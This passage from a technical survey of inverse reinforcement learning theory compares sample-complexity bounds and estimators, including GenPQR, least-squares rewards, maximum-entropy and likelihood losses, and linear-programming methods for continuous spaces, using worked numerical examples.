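| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor transitions are scarce, as expected of a method that learns from all transitions. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

GenPQR's accuracy also depends on the policy estimator. In a test with 1,000 trajectories, its squared error was 0.37 with a plain classifier and 0.63 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a more elaborate method that trains a reward network and a policy against each other. The raw log-policy had an error of 3.40, although it is a valid reward for comparing policies in that environment.

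Another experiment with 20 actions set ν to the expert's policy and estimated the baseline from separate records of states and outcomes. With 5,000 such records, each a ten-step trajectory, the squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. With the true policy and baseline, the error was 0.10.

These simulations use a soft-optimal expert and an anchor that earns 0, as the method assumes, so they don't test what happens when either assumption is wrong. The neural version also ran only eight rounds of regression. Since 0.9^8 is 0.43, the theorem guarantees little about these runs, and the good results must partly come from errors that cancel between actions.

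### The least-squares reward

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalisation that requires no anchor or outcome data. Of all the rewards that explain the policy, they choose the one with the smallest mean square over the state-action pairs the expert visits in the long run. In the one-state example, this gives rewards of 0.28 and −1.11, which average to zero when weighted by the expert's probabilities. The choice is a mathematical convention, not a claim about what the expert wants, so the car example's warning about new environments also applies.

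The convention has a statistical advantage. Finding the least-squares reward means projecting the log-policy orthogonally onto a linear space, which can't increase distances. So if the transitions and the long-run distribution are known, the error in the reward is at most λ times the error in the log-policy, without the factor 1/(1 − γ) in GenPQR's bound.

Belomestny and colleagues then ask how fast the error shrinks if the learner knows only that the expert's action values are smooth. States are points in a d-dimensional cube, and the action values have roughly β bounded derivatives. The learner sees one trajectory of N steps and fits the policy with a sparse neural network whose size grows with N. With high probability the squared error in the reward is of order

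(λ²Aτ/N)^(2β/(2β + d)),

up to logarithms, constants and a smaller term. The mixing time τ is the number of steps the process needs to approximately forget its starting point.

This bound doesn't contain S, and it holds for continuous states. But it gets much worse as d grows. Halving the root-mean-square error takes 4 × 2^(d/β) times as much data:

| State dimension d | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
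| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 128 | 23 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 16,384 | 256 | 32 |
| 50 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 134 million | 23,000 |

For the helicopter's twelve coordinates and β = 2, halving the error takes 256 times as much data. GenPQR's √(d_π/n) rate looks better because it depends on a class of fixed size containing the policy or coming close to it. If the learner knows only that the policy is smooth, the class has to grow with the data.

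A lower bound shows that no estimator achieves a better power of N in the worst case when V is the same known function for every candidate reward, so that only the policy part is uncertain. The bound does not strictly apply to the least-squares reward, because its V changes with the policy.

The projection requires the transition probabilities, which the learner usually doesn't know. Belomestny and colleagues therefore give an estimator that approximates the transitions with m basis functions and solves the resulting linear equations by small updates along a second expert trajectory. The approximation adds a term of order m^(−β/d)/(1 − γ) to the error bound. Ignoring constants, reducing m^(−β/d) to 0.1 with d = 12 and β = 2 takes a million basis functions. Another term contains constants that can grow with m and (1 − γ)^(−4), which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9. The theorem doesn't specify how to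 increase m with N, so the fast rate for the exact projection doesn't carry over to the version a computer can run.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set takes on the order of S expert queries even in linear MDPs. The results in this section avoid this dependence on S by changing both the assumptions and the target.

In a version of that proof's hard problem with random experts, one expert takes a₁ with probability 0.8 in each of a million equally likely states. Another does the same except in one state, where it takes a₁ with probability 0.2. If a₂ is an anchor with reward 0, the first expert's reward for a₁ is 1.39 in every state, and the second's is −1.39 in its unusual state. A learner that misses the unusual state is wrong by 2.77 there and right everywhere else, so its root-mean-square error is below 0.003. In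 the original problem, all states shared one reward parameter and the guarantee covered the whole feasible set, so missing that state put the answer far from the truth.

As with the feasible set, averaging alone isn't enough if the expert may behave arbitrarily in every state. The learner must also be able to generalise from some states to others, which is why GenPQR assumes a policy class of limited size and Belomestny and colleagues assume smoothness. Lazzati and colleagues' positive result for a known expert policy depends on a stronger assumption of the same kind.

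The expert's randomness turns the inequalities that define the feasible set into equations, so an estimated policy determines a single reward once the value function V is fixed. If the expert is deterministic, every action it avoids has a log-probability of minus infinity, and the equations don't determine how bad those actions are.

### Experts who are almost deterministic

Real experts may be close to this limit. Suppose a one-state problem has two actions, one better than the other by 1, and a learner that is given λ estimates this difference as λ times the log of the ratio of the two action counts. By the usual large-sample approximation, a standard error of 0.05 requires λ²/(0.05² π₁π₂) observations, where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two actions.

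| Temperature λ | Probability of the worse action | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 6,800 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 950 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 485 million |

A moderately random expert is the most informative. At high temperatures its choices are mostly noise, and at low temperatures its mistakes are so rare that the learner needs a great many demonstrations to observe them.

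Rare actions weaken some of the bounds more than others. GenPQR's bound contains 1/√π_min, but this comes from a crude step in the proof, which uses a factor of √(2/π_min) to convert the classifier's error into an error in log-probabilities. That factor is about 14 for π_min = 0.01. Belomestny and colleagues need only a factor of order √(2 + log(1/π_min)) for the same step, which is about 2.6, and their inequality would work in GenPQR's proof too. However, the bound for their computable estimator includes a constant that is at least 100 million if some action has a probability of at most 0.01 in every state.

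The average error can also be small when the error on rare actions is large, because the average weights each action by how often the expert takes it. Geng and colleagues warn that the logarithm becomes very large and negative when an estimated probability is too close to zero. The usual remedy is to clip the probabilities, and the GenPQR experiments use a minimum of 0.01. If the expert takes the second of two actions once in a million times, this clipping reduces the estimated difference in reward from 13.8 to 4.6. When the log-policy is the reward, nearly all of this error falls on the rare action, and the root-mean-square error is only about 0.01. When the rare action is the anchor, the error falls on the common action instead, and the root-mean-square error is 9.2. Rare actions are often the dangerous ones, such as steering off a cliff, so a reward used to train an agent needs to reflect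 how bad they are.

The estimates also depend on mistakes becoming rarer as they become more serious. The data can't confirm this, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Suppose a driver picks the worse of two actions 1% of the time through inattention, whatever the stakes. If the choice doesn't affect later states, the method infers a reward difference of log 99, about 4.6, whether the mistake scrapes a tyre or kills someone.

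## Fitting a linear reward: fast rates and the price of computation

GenPQR and the least-squares method start by estimating the expert's whole policy, so they need a class of policies that is limited or smooth. A learner can instead make assumptions about the reward. Suppose it is linear in d known features,

r_h(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ_h(s, a)⟩,

with the same weights θ at every step. The transitions can take any form, and the expert's policy can be complicated, because it results from planning with this reward. If the learner knows the environment and the temperature λ of a soft-optimal expert, the only unknowns are the d entries of θ.

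### Two losses for the same parameter

Let φ(τ) be the sum of the features along a demonstration τ, and let φ̂ be the average of these totals over n demonstrations. J⋆(θ) now denotes the best soft return under θ, which is the highest average of return plus entropy bonus that any policy reaches, and π_θ is the policy that reaches it. The min-max loss is

L_MM(θ) = J⋆(θ) − ⟨θ, φ̂⟩,

the best soft return minus the expert's average return in the data. J⋆ is a maximum over policies, and the learner minimises the loss over θ, hence the name.

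Up to a constant, this loss estimates the soft version of non-compatibility. The zero reward always minimises the original version, and the entropy bonus removes this weakness. A soft-optimal agent with zero reward chooses all actions equally often, so the zero reward now fits only an expert that does the same. The gradient of J⋆ at θ is the average feature total of π_θ, so the loss is lowest where π_θ and the expert have the same average feature totals. Among all policies with those averages, π_θ has the highest entropy, so the method is also called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

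Maximum likelihood instead looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Its loss is

L_ML(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_h log π_θ(a_h^i | s_h^i),

where i numbers the demonstrations.

With one state, one step and two actions, both methods reduce to logistic regression. Suppose the only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and λ = 1. The expert then takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and both losses equal log(1 + e^θ) − p̂θ, where p̂ is the share of demonstrations with the first action. The loss is smallest when θ equals the log-odds, log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). If the true probability is 0.8, the true θ is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The second derivative of the loss there is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so with 1,000 demonstrations the standard error of the estimated θ is 1/√(0.16 × 1,000) ≈ 0.08.

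### Where the losses differ

In longer episodes, the softmax rule λ log π_θ(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) connects the two losses. Write V̄_{h+1}(s_h, a_h) for the average value of the next state. Summing over the steps of one demonstration gives

−λ Σ_h log π_θ(a_h | s_h) = J⋆(θ) − ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩ + luck,

luck = V_1(s_1) − J⋆(θ) + Σ_{h<H} [V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V̄_{h+1}(s_h, a_h)].

The left side is λ times the likelihood loss for this demonstration, and the first two terms on the right are its min-max loss. Luck is how much better than average the starting state and each later state were, measured by the values under θ.

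Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this identity in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Luck averages to zero for any expert, because the expert chooses actions but doesn't control which next state the environment draws. With unlimited data, the two losses are therefore equal up to the factor λ. The same holds on every finite dataset if the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, because then luck is always zero. Otherwise, the luck in a finite dataset usually doesn't cancel out, and since it depends on θ, the two methods give different estimates.

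### Curvature and the 1/n rate

The precision of the min-max estimate depends on the curvature matrix M(θ), which contains the second derivatives of J⋆. This matrix measures how much behaviour changes as θ moves in each direction. If two quite different rewards lead to almost the same behaviour, the curvature between them is small and the learner needs many demonstrations to tell them apart.

M(θ) also has an explicit form in terms of feature advantages. The feature advantage of an action is the average feature total from that step on after taking the action, minus the same average when π_θ chooses the action. M(θ) is the outer product of each feature advantage with itself, summed over the steps of an episode, averaged over episodes and divided by λ. It equals λ times the Fisher information, the usual measure of how much information one observation gives about a parameter.

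The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour holds for general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Let θ⋆ minimise the loss with unlimited data, let θ̂ minimise it on n demonstrations, and write M for M(θ⋆). The theorem assumes that the curvature is at least κ > 0 in every direction and that no feature total is longer than B. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

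(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ⋆) ≤ constant × [ d⋆ log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(κn²) ].

The left side is a squared error that gives more weight to directions that affect behaviour more. The effective dimension d⋆ is the trace of ΣM⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals across demonstrations. It measures the noise in the data relative to the curvature. If transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some θ in the class, d⋆ = λd. In all cases, d⋆ is at most B²/κ.

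The excess loss also falls as 1/n. It equals λ times the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned policy's distribution of trajectories is from the expert's. Earlier bounds fell only as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, reducing the excess loss to 0.001 takes a thousand demonstrations at the new rate and a million at the old one. The error in θ still falls as 1/√n, as in logistic regression, but the excess loss falls faster because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

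Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave what they describe as the first sample bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gave guarantees for rewards learned from finitely many demonstrations, but those guarantees required uniform coverage of the states. The 2026 theorem drops this condition. It also allows an expert that isn't soft-optimal for any linear reward, in which case θ⋆ is the best-fitting parameter.

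The proof uses the fact that sampling affects the loss only through φ̂. The loss on the data equals the loss with unlimited data plus a linear term, whose slope Δ is the error in the d average features. Near its minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so the linear term moves the minimizer by about M⁻¹Δ. The excess loss is at most the slope times this movement. Both are of order 1/√n, so their product is of order 1/n. A vector version of Bernstein's inequality bounds Δ, which gives the term d⋆/n.

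This argument would fail if the bowl flattened out before the new minimum. Let B_A be an upper bound on the sum of the feature advantages along any episode. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature changes by at most a factor of e when θ moves a distance of λ/B_A. The sample has to be large enough to keep the estimate within this region, which takes a number of demonstrations of order

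(B_A/(λκ)) · max(B_A d⋆/λ, B) · log(1/δ).

One can always take B_A = 2HB, and 2B is enough if transitions are deterministic.

In the logistic example with δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof mean that the theorem requires about 460 demonstrations. At 1,000, it bounds the error in θ by about 0.5, whereas the usual 95% interval is ±0.16. Longer episodes require far more demonstrations. With ten features of length at most 1 per step, 20 steps and κ = λ = 1, the theorem requires about 1.2 million for deterministic transitions and at least 470 million for random ones. A second version of the theorem holds for any number of demonstrations, but its bound on the squared error is larger by a factor of up to (1 + 2B_A B_θ/λ)², where B_θ is the largest allowed length of θ.

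Nearly deterministic experts are again a problem, because κ becomes tiny. If the better of two actions is worth 1 more than the other and λ = 0.1, the guarantee for a single choice applies only with at least about 1.6 million demonstrations.

None of these formulas contains the number of states. In the earlier example of a random expert with one unusual state in a million, all states now share θ, so the unusual state changes the best-fitting θ by only about four millionths.

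For deterministic transitions, no method can improve on the bound's order by more than logarithmic factors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, however small the range in which the learner already knows θ lies, some expert in that range leads to a squared error of at least cλd/n with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. They place at least 8^d parameters so close together that n demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell them apart. The constant c in their proof is about 0.00014, so the lower bound matches the upper bound only in order.

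### Directions one environment cannot reveal

The curvature is zero in a direction exactly when moving θ in that direction leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged, as reward shaping does. These directions are the same at every θ.

The condition κ > 0 therefore fails for the features of any linear MDP with at least two steps, because these features can always express a constant reward. To fix this, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour project θ onto the directions with positive curvature and take κ to be the smallest positive curvature. The discarded directions may still matter in another environment.

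Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. The learner has a finite list of environments with the same reward and different transitions, such as a driving simulator with several road conditions. It first cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of θ. Then it repeatedly picks the environment whose curvature matrix, computed at the current estimate, adds most in directions where the data so far are weak.

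After N demonstrations, the learned policy's loss under the true reward is of order d⋆d_U/N in every listed environment, up to logarithmic factors. Here d⋆ is a similar effective dimension, and d_U is the number of directions that the listed environments together reveal. The number of listed environments affects only the warm-up phase. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an additional term for directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce this term.

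In a test with 100 random mazes of 49 cells, the selection rule without warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where an expert's random wandering shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. The warm-up in the theorem seems much longer than necessary, since its information requirement grows with H⁴ and the rule did best without it. These experiments don't test large state spaces, because every state had its own feature, so d grew with the number of states.

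### How luck affects the min-max estimate

With random transitions, the min-max loss counts lucky outcomes as the expert's doing. Suppose a car starts in its lane, the driver holds steady with probability 0.8 and turns otherwise, and being in the lane at the second step earns reward θ, with λ = 1. The min-max method chooses θ to make the predicted share of cars in the lane equal the observed share. Maximum likelihood uses the driver's actions and the known transition probabilities, but not where the car ended up.

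| Chance of being in lane after steady / turn | True θ | Effective dimension d⋆ | Standard error, min-max | Standard error, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 / 0.2 | 1.98 | 2.3 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 13.9 | 156 | 9.9 | 0.79 |

The standard errors are large-sample approximations for 1,000 demonstrations. In the last row, steering has little effect on where the car ends up, so nearly all the variation in outcomes is luck. The min-max method then needs 156 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same precision.

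In general, if the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class, d⋆ equals λd plus a term for the randomness of the starting state and the transitions. The corresponding quantity for maximum likelihood is always λd on the same scale, which matches the lower bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, for such an expert and any sample size, maximum likelihood achieves a squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between two distributions) of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. But this guarantee applies to the exact minimiser of the likelihood loss, which may be hard to find.

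### The likelihood can be non-convex

Like non-compatibility, the min-max loss is convex. The likelihood loss adds the luck term, which contains differences between convex functions, and these need not be convex.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states x and y, two actions and λ = 1. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and all other rewards are 0. In the only demonstration, the agent takes b, lands in y and takes a. The table shows their three values of the likelihood loss and also includes the min-max loss and luck.

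| θ_x, θ_y | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1, 3 (halfway) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The likelihood loss in this example is higher at the halfway point than at either end, so it isn't convex. The min-max loss is lower there. But the likelihood loss is convex whenever the later transitions are deterministic, even if the starting state is random.

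One non-convex example with a single demonstration doesn't prove that maximum likelihood is intractable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random transitions is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even with finitely many states. With very large samples, the learner can compute the min-max estimate and then correct it with one Newton step, a textbook technique that uses the slope and curvature of the likelihood loss. In a fixed problem where the expert fits the model, this reaches the precision of maximum likelihood as n grows. But the min-max estimate must already be close to the truth, and in the last row of the car table 1,000 demonstrations are far too few for that, so the difficulty is at realistic sample sizes.

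### Solving the planning problem

Although the min-max loss is convex, evaluating it can take a lot of computation, because each value of J⋆(θ) requires solving a complete planning problem in a known environment. Working backwards through a table takes on the order of HS²A operations, so computing time grows with the number of states even though the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on it.

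Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reduce the problem to a repeated game. In each round, one player adjusts the reward and the other adjusts the policy. A player's regret is the total by which its choices fall short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. After K rounds, the excess loss on the data for the average of the K rewards is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by K. Gradient steps keep the reward player's regret to order √K. If the policy player's regret is also of order √K, the optimisation error is of order 1/√K, so reducing it to the statistical error of order 1/n takes about n² rounds.

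For the policy player, the learner can call a planning oracle, a procedure that returns a nearly optimal policy for any reward, but then every round contains a full reinforcement learning problem. Small policy updates would take less computation. Researchers have proved √K regret for such updates in finite environments and in linear MDPs, but they worked without the entropy bonus and used the bounds to guarantee the quality of a policy, not of the recovered reward. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) noted how little theory there was on the convergence of methods based on this game, despite their practical success.

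Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) took an earlier step in this direction in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Their algorithm makes one policy improvement between reward updates instead of solving the planning problem each time, and the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Each reward update samples one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the current policy, then moves the reward parameters in the direction that raises the expert's return relative to the policy's.

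For rewards that may be non-linear in their parameters, Zeng and colleagues prove that the squared slope of the likelihood, averaged over K iterations, is of order 1/√K. The algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters don't change the likelihood to first order, but this point may not be the best fit. The proof also assumes that the learner can compute the soft action values exactly and run its policy in the environment, and that under every policy the effect of the starting state fades quickly.

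For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues make the stronger claim that their algorithm finds a globally optimal reward. They prove that maximum likelihood is then the dual of the maximum-entropy problem, and therefore concave. The proof applies to the expected likelihood, and the counterexample above shows that it doesn't extend to finite data with random transitions. But the algorithm updates the reward using the difference between the expert's feature totals and the policy's, which on a fixed dataset is the gradient of the min-max loss. In the linear case the algorithm therefore has a convex objective, but this is the min-max loss rather than the likelihood it is named after.

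In a transfer test, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from one trajectory of a simulated ant-like robot and used it to train a disabled version of the robot. The disabled robot scored 188, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward and 156 with the best competing method. This implementation replaced the exact action values with neural estimates, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, extended the analysis to estimated action values and neural-network rewards. Sufficiently wide networks behave almost like linear functions of their parameters, so a stationary point is close to a global optimum. The average squared slope falls only as K^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many iterations, compared with four times for Zeng and colleagues' algorithm. The experiments used layers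 of 64 units, which are too narrow for the theory to guarantee much.

Two steps in Zhang and colleagues' argument are also doubtful. They treat the likelihood and the min-max objective as equal on a finite dataset, but the luck term generally makes them differ when transitions are random. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is proportional to 1/m², where m is the width of the network, so it falls below one for a wide enough network. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the fitted reward as if the learner had chosen it before seeing the data.

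## Continuous state spaces treated with linear programs

Zeng and colleagues, like others who fit a linear reward, solve at least part of a planning problem for every reward they try. Linear programming avoids this by treating the reward and the value function as unknowns in a single problem. It also works for continuous states and actions, although the problem then has infinitely many constraints.

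### From planning to linear constraints

For discounted rewards, let μ(s, a) be the sum over all time steps t of γ^t times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The return of a policy is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in these visit frequencies. A table of non-negative numbers μ belongs to some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = ν(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} p(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a),

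where ν is the distribution of starting states. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts and arrivals there. Planning is therefore a linear program that maximises the return under these balance equations.

Every linear program has a dual, which in this case looks for the lowest upper bound on the return. Its unknowns are values V(s), and it requires the slack

G(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − r(s, a)

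to be non-negative for every state and action. The upper bound is then Σ ν(s) V(s). By the balance equations, this bound minus the expert's return equals Σ μ_E(s, a) G(s, a), where μ_E is the expert's visit frequency. The expert is therefore optimal exactly when some V makes G non-negative everywhere and zero wherever the expert goes.

In the car example, let γ = 0.9, let every episode start in the lane, and let the reward be 1 in the lane and 0 on the verge.

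| State | Action | Expert's visit frequency | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Steady | 8.69 | 0 |
| Lane | Turn | 0 | 0.92 |
| Verge | Steady | 0 | 0.46 |
| Verge | Turn | 1.31 | 0 |

In the inverse problem, r is also unknown, but the conditions remain linear because G is linear in r and V together. The slack corresponds to the loss A in the explicit form of a feasible reward. Kim and colleagues use the finite version of these constraints. With continuous states, there is one inequality for every point of the state-action space, and r and V are functions with infinitely many degrees of freedom.

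### Approximate feasibility

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, turn this infinite problem into one a computer can solve. They assume that states and actions lie in closed, bounded sets, and that rewards and the average value of the next state change at a limited rate between nearby points. The expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

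They call a reward ε-inverse-feasible if some V satisfies

Σ μ_E(s, a) G(s, a) ≤ ε and G(s, a) ≥ −ε everywhere,

with an integral in place of the sum. They prove that this holds exactly when the expert's return is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the best possible. The approximate set therefore contains the rewards whose non-compatibility is at most this number. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 101, so ε has to be small to mean much.

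Kamoutsi and colleagues also prove that, for every reward in the approximate set, there is a feasible reward under which the learned policy does almost as well as the expert. This result adds nothing, because the zero reward always meets the condition.

### Excluding trivial rewards

Requiring the integral of G over the whole state-action space to be 1 excludes the zero reward and other constant rewards. Under a constant reward, all actions are equally good, so the optimal V has zero slack everywhere and fails this condition.

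The argument holds only if the starting states cover the state space. If no policy can reach some region, the learner can raise V there. This creates slack without affecting the expert, so the zero reward is not ruled out.

The condition also becomes weaker when ε is positive. With zero reward and a constant V, the slack is the same everywhere, and it integrates to 1 over the space if it equals 1/volume. The expert's total slack is then 1/((1 − γ) × volume). If ε is at least this large, the zero reward satisfies every constraint, so a guarantee is informative only for smaller ε.

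### Finitely many functions and sampled constraints

The learner next restricts r to weighted sums of n_r chosen functions and V to weighted sums of n_V others. The absolute values of the weights in each sum may total at most θ. The program then minimises ε over n = n_r + n_V + 1 unknowns, including ε itself. If the chosen functions can represent the true reward and its value function exactly, the minimum is 0. Otherwise, the minimum is at most a constant times the distance between these two functions and their best approximations, measured in both values and slopes. For γ = 0.99, this constant is at least about 60,000.

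There are still infinitely many inequalities, so the learner draws N state-action pairs at random and imposes G ≥ −ε only at those. Let g(ρ) be a lower bound on the probability that a draw lands within distance ρ of any given point, and let L bound how fast the constraint can change. With q = g(ε/L), the theorem requires an N for which

Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(N, i) q^i (1 − q)^{N−i} ≤ δ,

where C(N, i) is the binomial coefficient. The solution is then (ε̃ + ε)-inverse-feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε̃ is the minimum of the sampled program.

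The proof first shows that the solution violates the inequality on a region of probability at most q. This region is too small to contain a ball of radius ε/L, so every point in it is within about ε/L of a point where the inequality holds. The violation is therefore at most ε.

Kamoutsi and colleagues give a sufficient number of constraints in closed form:

N = (2/q) log(1/δ) + 2n + (2n/q) log(2/q).

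If a state and an action together have D coordinates, g(ρ) is of order ρ^D, so the number of constraints grows as (L/ε)^D times a logarithmic factor. The table gives values of the closed form for uniform sampling from a unit cube, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, n = 13 and δ = 0.05.

| Coordinates D | ε/L = 0.1 | ε/L = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,000 | 72,000 |
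| 4 | 2.6 million | 54 million |
| 16 | 10^19 | 8 × 10^23 |

A helicopter with twelve state coordinates and four controls has D = 16. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that sampling constraints where the expert goes might scale better, but they leave this open. It is difficult because the constraints also have to rule out better behaviour where the expert doesn't go.

Other papers avoid sampling. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) approximate the unknown functions by polynomials and enforce the inequality through sums of squares, which are never negative. Their method requires the learner to know the transition probabilities. They prove that the expert's shortfall under the estimated reward vanishes as the polynomial order and the number of demonstrations grow, but this consistency result doesn't bound the work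 needed to reach a given accuracy. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) extends the approach to noisy observations of the expert.

### Learning from demonstrations and a simulator

When the learner doesn't know the expert's policy or the transitions, it replaces the averages in the program with sample averages. If the reward functions have absolute values of at most K, a sufficient number of expert trajectories is

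8K²θ² n_r log(8n_r/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

each about log(2/ε)/(1 − γ) steps long. This number contains neither S nor D. It can still be large. For a cube of volume 1 with γ = 0.9, ten reward functions, K = 1, θ = 11, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 7 million. (The zero reward passes here at ε = 10.)

The learner needs many more samples from the simulator. To estimate the average of V at each of the N sampled pairs, it needs on the order of θ²n_V log(n_V N)/ε² next states. The curse of dimensionality therefore increases the number of simulator samples and the computing time, but not the number of demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues' order-S lower bound doesn't apply, because the learner returns one reward with low non-compatibility instead of the whole feasible set.

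Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a system with one state coordinate and one control, both between −10 and 10. The next state was −1.5 times the current state plus the control plus noise, and the expert minimised the sum of the squared state and the squared control, with γ = 0.99. The learner used nine functions to represent the cost, including the squared state and the squared control, and three to represent the value. Over 1,000 runs, the learned cost was more likely to be approximately feasible with larger samples. The method needed many more sampled pairs when the transitions were unknown.

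The method needed far fewer constraints than the theorem requires. In this system, the zero reward satisfies the program at ε = 0.25, so that accuracy is uninformative. Even so, with δ = 0.05, the theorem requires more than 600 billion constraints to reach it, mainly because one of the nine cost functions is very steep at the corners. The result shows that the bound is loose for an easy two-dimensional problem, but it doesn't show how the method scales.

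### Expanding the transitions in a series

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) places the constraints on a grid. In its main setting, a state is a number between −1 and 1, there are A actions, and the reward depends only on the state. The learner knows the expert's policy and has generative access to the environment.

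They write the probability density of the next state as a series,

p_a(s′ | s) = Σ_{i,j} φ_i(s′) Z^a_{ij} φ_j(s),

where the functions φ_i are orthonormal. This means that the square of each integrates to 1 and the product of any two integrates to 0. Suitably scaled sines and cosines are an example. Two transitions in a row then correspond to multiplying two coefficient matrices, much as in a finite space.

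They write the reward as Σ α_i φ_i(s) and assume that the expert always takes a₁. The advantage of a₁ over another action a is then proportional to αᵀF^aφ(s), where

F^a = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (Z^{a₁})^t (Z^{a₁} − Z^a).

The expert is strictly optimal when this is positive for every s and every a ≠ a₁. The algorithm has four steps.

1. For each action, draw n states uniformly and observe one next state from each. Estimate Z^a_{ij} as twice the average of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s), for i and j up to a cutoff k, and set the remaining coefficients to zero.
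2. Calculate the matrices F^a from these estimates.
3. Choose ⌈2/c⌉ grid points so that every state is within distance c of one.
4. Find the α with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which αᵀF^aφ(s) ≥ 1 at every grid point, for every a ≠ a₁.

The last step, a linear program with k reward weights and ⌈2/c⌉(A − 1) advantage constraints, takes most of the computing time. A bound ρ on the slope of the advantage ensures that the advantage stays positive between grid points.

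The guarantee requires the problem to be β-separable, as in Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound. Some α whose absolute entries sum to 1 must make αᵀF^aφ(s) at least β > cρ everywhere. Let Δ bound the sum of the absolute entries in any row of Z^a, with γΔ < ½. If the discarded coefficients are small enough, the reward is correct with probability at least 1 − δ when n is at least

max{32, 512/((β − cρ)²(½ − γΔ)⁴)} · k² log(2k²A/δ).

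For β = 0.1, cρ = 0.05, γΔ = 0.25, k = 10, A = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is about 49 billion samples per action. With sines and cosines and sufficiently smooth transitions, the cutoff k only needs to be of order 1/√β. The number of samples is then of order β^(−3) log(1/(βδ)), so halving β requires about eight times as many samples.

If the orthonormal basis includes a constant function, the theorem applies only for γ < ½, where rewards more than a few steps ahead count for little. Probabilities integrate to 1, so the row for the constant function contains a 1, which makes Δ at least 1. Dropping this function from the reward would probably remove the restriction, since adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour.

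Separability is a deeper problem. If action values vary continuously with the state, the advantage of the expert's action shrinks to zero wherever the expert switches to another action. No β > 0 then satisfies the condition, so the theorem covers only experts who take the same action in every state. Relabelling the actions state by state removes this restriction in a finite space, but in a continuous space it makes the transition densities jump at the switching points, which violates the condition on Δ.

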